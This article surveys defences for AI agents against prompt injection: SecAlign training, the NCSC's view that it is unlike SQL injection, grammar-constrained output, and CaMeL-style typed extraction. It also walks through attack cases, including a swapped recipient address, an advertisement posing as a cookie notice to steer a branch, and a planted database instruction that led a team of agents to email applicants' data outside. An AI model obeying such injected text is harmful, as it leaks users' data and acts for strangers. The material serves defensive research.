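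*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) improves on StruQ's training, which shows the model only the correct response to an input containing an injected instruction. SecAlign also shows it a response that obeys the injected instruction, and trains it to prefer the correct one. Against models trained this way, handwritten attacks failed completely, and optimised attacks mostly succeeded in less than 10 percent of cases.

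*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports a serious side effect of SecAlign. In AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out 97 tasks with simulated email, bank, chat and travel tools, SecAlign reduced the share of tasks that a larger Llama model completed from 59.8 to 6.2 percent. The injected instruction had always been at the end of the data during training, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction it read, which in AgentDojo was often the user's request.

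The new version puts about half of the injections at the beginning and takes its training answers from the model itself. With it, the same model completed 84.5 percent of the tasks, and attacks succeeded in 1.9 percent of cases, down from 14.7 percent. The other models tested did not complete more tasks than before, and the researchers can't fully explain why this one did. Attackers who adapt their text to this kind of defence still often succeed, and Chen and colleagues state that prompt injection is not solved.

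### The comparison with SQL injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison with databases dangerous. David C, one of the centre's technical directors, explains in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database engine processes commands and data differently. With a prepared statement, the engine can never treat the data as a command, whatever they contain. A language model processes all text the same way, by predicting the next token from everything before it. Markers and training add a distinction between commands and data that the underlying technology doesn't have.

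StruQ's comparison with prepared statements holds only until the text enters the model. Both StruQ and a prepared statement take instructions and data separately. The database's code then keeps them apart, while StruQ relies on the model's training to do so.

David C suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges for the attacker's benefit. Developers can repair an ordinary one, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make a successful attack less likely and less harmful. To do so, David C recommends enforcing fixed rules outside the model. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

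SQL injection became known in the 1990s but peaked only around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. David C fears the same pattern with AI, as companies add models to most of their applications.

### The inseparability argument

The NCSC article says only that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in a broad class of models. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model, and in most models a word has the same embedding whoever wrote it. The proof applies to models that meet three conditions:

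- Trusted and untrusted text go through the same calculations.
- Nothing in the design enforces a separation between them that an attacker can't tamper with.
- The results of these calculations decide whether the model refuses a request or calls a tool.

The paper defines a security property called semantic-faithful control. It requires the model to make the same decisions about refusals and tool calls for any two untrusted texts with the same meaning, even if one has odd spelling or a meaningless string at the end.

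The argument begins with a detector that has to guess from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text is trusted. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

error = ½ × (1 − d)

Here d measures how distinct the two kinds of text are, from 0 if the model's internal numbers for them follow the same distribution to 1 if the distributions don't overlap. With d = 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5 percent of the time. Next, Pant and colleagues point out that untrusted text influences the model's decisions, since a model that ignored it couldn't answer questions about it. Finally, any meaning can be expressed in endless ways, and training covers only a finite number of them, so it can't guarantee the right decision for the rest.

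The formula is standard, but the proof has gaps. Pant and colleagues show an overlap between the two kinds of text only for single tokens out of context. They assume it for the numbers that the model computes later, after position and markers have had an effect. They support this assumption with measurements from a Llama model of how close the two groups of numbers are, but groups can be very close without overlapping.

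The last step is a bigger problem because it moves from "training can't guarantee the same decision" to "the decision differs", but a model can be right about cases it has never encountered. Suppose a model learned to decide on tool calls only from the first word of the developer's instructions. Untrusted text would still enter the calculation but never change the decision, so this model would have the property after finite training. It would be of little use, but it shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. The paper includes technical assumptions that would probably exclude such a model, but according to the paper, the main result doesn't need them.

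The property is also different from resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeyed every instruction in every file, however worded, would have the property and be completely vulnerable. Another model might ignore all injected instructions but refuse a harmless request because of its odd spelling, in which case it would lack the property and still be safe from injection.

Pant and colleagues dismiss markers because an attacker can type them into the data. StruQ's filter prevents this, but the model can still ignore a genuine marker. Pant and colleagues' own experiment doesn't show a successful attack, since two small models refused the harmful requests in all five injection attempts.

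The argument does support the weaker conclusion that training on examples can't by itself guarantee safety. This is true of almost any learned system and doesn't indicate how often the defence will fail. But it is a good reason to let a separate program decide about tool calls, as Pant and colleagues and the NCSC article both recommend.

### Grammars for what the model writes

Such a program can use a grammar because tool calls are much simpler than English. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), von Hippel and Miyazono concentrate on two kinds of model output, tool calls and structured output (data in a fixed format such as JSON). Maitai, a company that hosts language models, told them that 21.2 percent of its customers' requests involved structured output and 32.7 percent involved tool calls.

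Both kinds of output can have a complete formal grammar. The model may read anything and misunderstand it, but the harness carries out only what the grammar allows. A recogniser can therefore reject an invalid tool call before it has any effect, as LangSec researchers intended.

Von Hippel and Miyazono found that developers were often careless in how they parsed model output. Developers added features to their output parsers on demand and ran the parsers inside the main application without a sandbox. Many programs prompted the model for JSON, tried to parse the answer, and forced whatever came back into the expected shape, sometimes with missing values. Von Hippel and Miyazono recommend strict types and rules for each tool. For instance, a database tool could accept only a safe subset of the query language, as Dejector did, or work on a temporary copy of the database.

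Developers can also prevent the model from writing invalid output. Von Hippel and Miyazono credit this technique, grammar-constrained generation, to Willard and Louf. A model gives every possible next token a probability. Before the program running the model picks one, an automaton identifies which tokens could continue a valid output, and the program sets the probability of all others to zero.

Suppose the answer has to be "rent" or "travel", each a single token, and the model prefers to start with a polite phrase:

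| Next token | Model's probability | After applying the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.70 | 0 |
| rent | 0.20 | 0.20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.67 |
| travel | 0.10 | 0.10 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.33 |

For nested formats such as JSON, the automaton also needs a stack. The output is always well formed unless a length limit cuts it off early. A strict grammar can also hide a problem, because the model has to choose a category even when an invoice fits neither, so the developer should add "unknown" to the list.

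A grammar for tool calls doesn't usually prevent a harmful call, because an email to an attacker has the same form as one to a colleague. The developer can list the permitted recipients in the grammar. This may work well for an agent that writes only to a company's own accounts department, but it doesn't work for a general assistant, whose user may want to write to anyone.

Agents also send messages to each other, and CBCL is a language that gives those messages a grammar. Its developer, Hugo O'Connor, describes in the 2026 LangSec abstracts how CBCL keeps every message within the deterministic context-free languages. Equivalence is decidable for this class, so two companies could confirm that their CBCL grammars match.

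Agents can extend CBCL while they run by sending each other definitions of new vocabulary, which are ordinary messages in the same language. An extension must not expand without limit, exceed declared resource limits, or alter the core vocabulary. O'Connor verified these rules with the proof checker Lean. These rules make messages safe to parse, but a well-formed message can still contain a harmful request from a stranger's document.

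### CaMeL and typed extraction

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, limits what can pass from an untrusted document to the part of the agent that acts. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL works. If a user asks for the latest invoice to be entered in the accounts, the steps are roughly as follows:

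1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which fetches the invoice, extracts three values and makes the entry.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. The privileged model doesn't see the invoice.
3. When the program needs a value from the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and specifies the type of the answer, such as a date.
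4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, a small function that checks the values and their labels. It allows the call or blocks it, and the system can ask the user to approve a doubtful one.

An instruction in the invoice can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the invoice, but it can still change a value. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can replace the address with their own. Willison's original proposal had this weakness. In CaMeL, the label shows that the address came from the notes, so a policy can require approval before the agent writes to an unknown recipient.

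The security results are good, but sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59, though its developers may not have got the best possible performance from CaMeL, a competing system.

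In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), one of whom helped develop CaMeL, also found a considerable drop in performance. On a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest. One difficulty is that the privileged model must write its program before any tool returns a result, so it needs an exact description of each tool's output.

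Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users may start to approve requests without reading them if the system asks too often.

### How much an invoice can say

A typed value protects an agent because an attacker can fit little information into it. The number of bits a field can carry is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values it allows. The table assumes that the invoice is from the past year and for less than 100,000 dollars.

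| Field | Allowed values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| date | 365 | 8.5 |
| amount, from $0.01 to $99,999.99 | 9,999,999 | 23.3 |
| category | 8 | 3 |
| total | | 34.8 |

The whole record holds less than 40 bits of information, the size of five letters of ordinary text. An attacker who completely controls the quarantined model can choose any allowed date, amount and category, but can't write a sentence. There are only eight categories, and the developer can work out in advance what the agent will do with each.

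Now suppose the developer adds a field for remarks, with up to 200 characters. A standard English keyboard has 95 printable characters, so this field can carry:

200 × log₂ 95 ≈ 1,314 bits

A free-text field, such as the remarks on an invoice, has enough room for an instruction to forward someone's mail. The instruction does no harm while it sits in a database, but another agent may read it months later when preparing a report, and the prompt injection then works as if the fields had no types. Some text fields can be replaced with typed ones. If a company has 512 approved suppliers, for example, the quarantined model that reads the invoice can choose a supplier from the list, which conveys only 9 bits of information, instead of copying the name.

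**False values.** A grammar can't detect a value that is well-formed but wrong. If the invoice is for $480, an injected instruction might make the quarantined model return $48,000, which is also a valid amount. The amount could also be wrong because the model misread the page or a dishonest supplier asked for more. To catch these errors, the agent has to compare the amount with something the sender doesn't control, such as the company's purchase order, or ask a person.

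*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a strict policy under which an agent may send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. An agent that pays the amount on an invoice would always break this rule. It could instead pay the amount in the purchase order and use the invoice only as a check.

Three bits can also be enough to cause harm if the category determines what happens next. For example, if the agent pays electricity bills without approval, an attacker only has to get an invoice classified as one.

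### Later work on CaMeL

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack branch steering. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so its program has to provide for everything that might appear there. These programs contained about 40 branches on average, versus about 4 in AgentDojo. The adapted agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models without CaMeL.

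An attacker can't add a branch to the program but can influence which one the agent takes. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the program already had a branch for closing such notices. Policies are little help here, because the same click could close a notice or open a malicious website.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence with more decisions made in advance. It limits each branch to certain websites and tools. If the task needs a security-critical value that no trusted source can supply, the system asks the user for it before the agent starts.

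CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications. One agent read the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

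The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects an instruction if any part of it came from a tool. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to test newer models.

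CaMeLoT checks the privileged model's program before the agent calls any tool. It converts the program into a finite-state machine and examines every path through it. For example, if a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeLoT would reject a program that lacks the approval step. It would also show the model which path breaks the rule so that the model can correct the program. The conversion simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

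### Which tasks fit typed fields

Typed fields suit tasks for which a developer can define the possible answers in advance, such as entering invoices, finding a free time for a meeting, or sorting customer messages by department. The program needs only a few facts from the document and can often check them against other records.

A translation, a summary or a reply to a letter has to be free text. CaMeL can still produce a summary if the interpreter sends it to the user's screen without the privileged model ever reading it. A malicious document could then make the summary misleading, but it couldn't make the agent call a tool. This protection ends if the user pastes the summary into a new request, because the agent then treats it as the user's own words.

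Some requests fit a grammar only in part. In one AgentDojo task, quoted by Chen and colleagues, the agent must read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment accordingly. A new amount is a typed value that the user can approve. If the notice also gives a new bank account, its number may be well formed but belong to a fraudster, so the user should confirm it with the landlord by phone.

Typed fields don't work when the document contains the steps to carry out. A coding agent asked to follow an installation guide has to take instructions from a stranger. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of CaMeL and similar designs. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who accept such limits and deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". A company could give its invoice agent typed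 fields and access to the accounts, and run the coding agent in a disposable sandbox without credentials.
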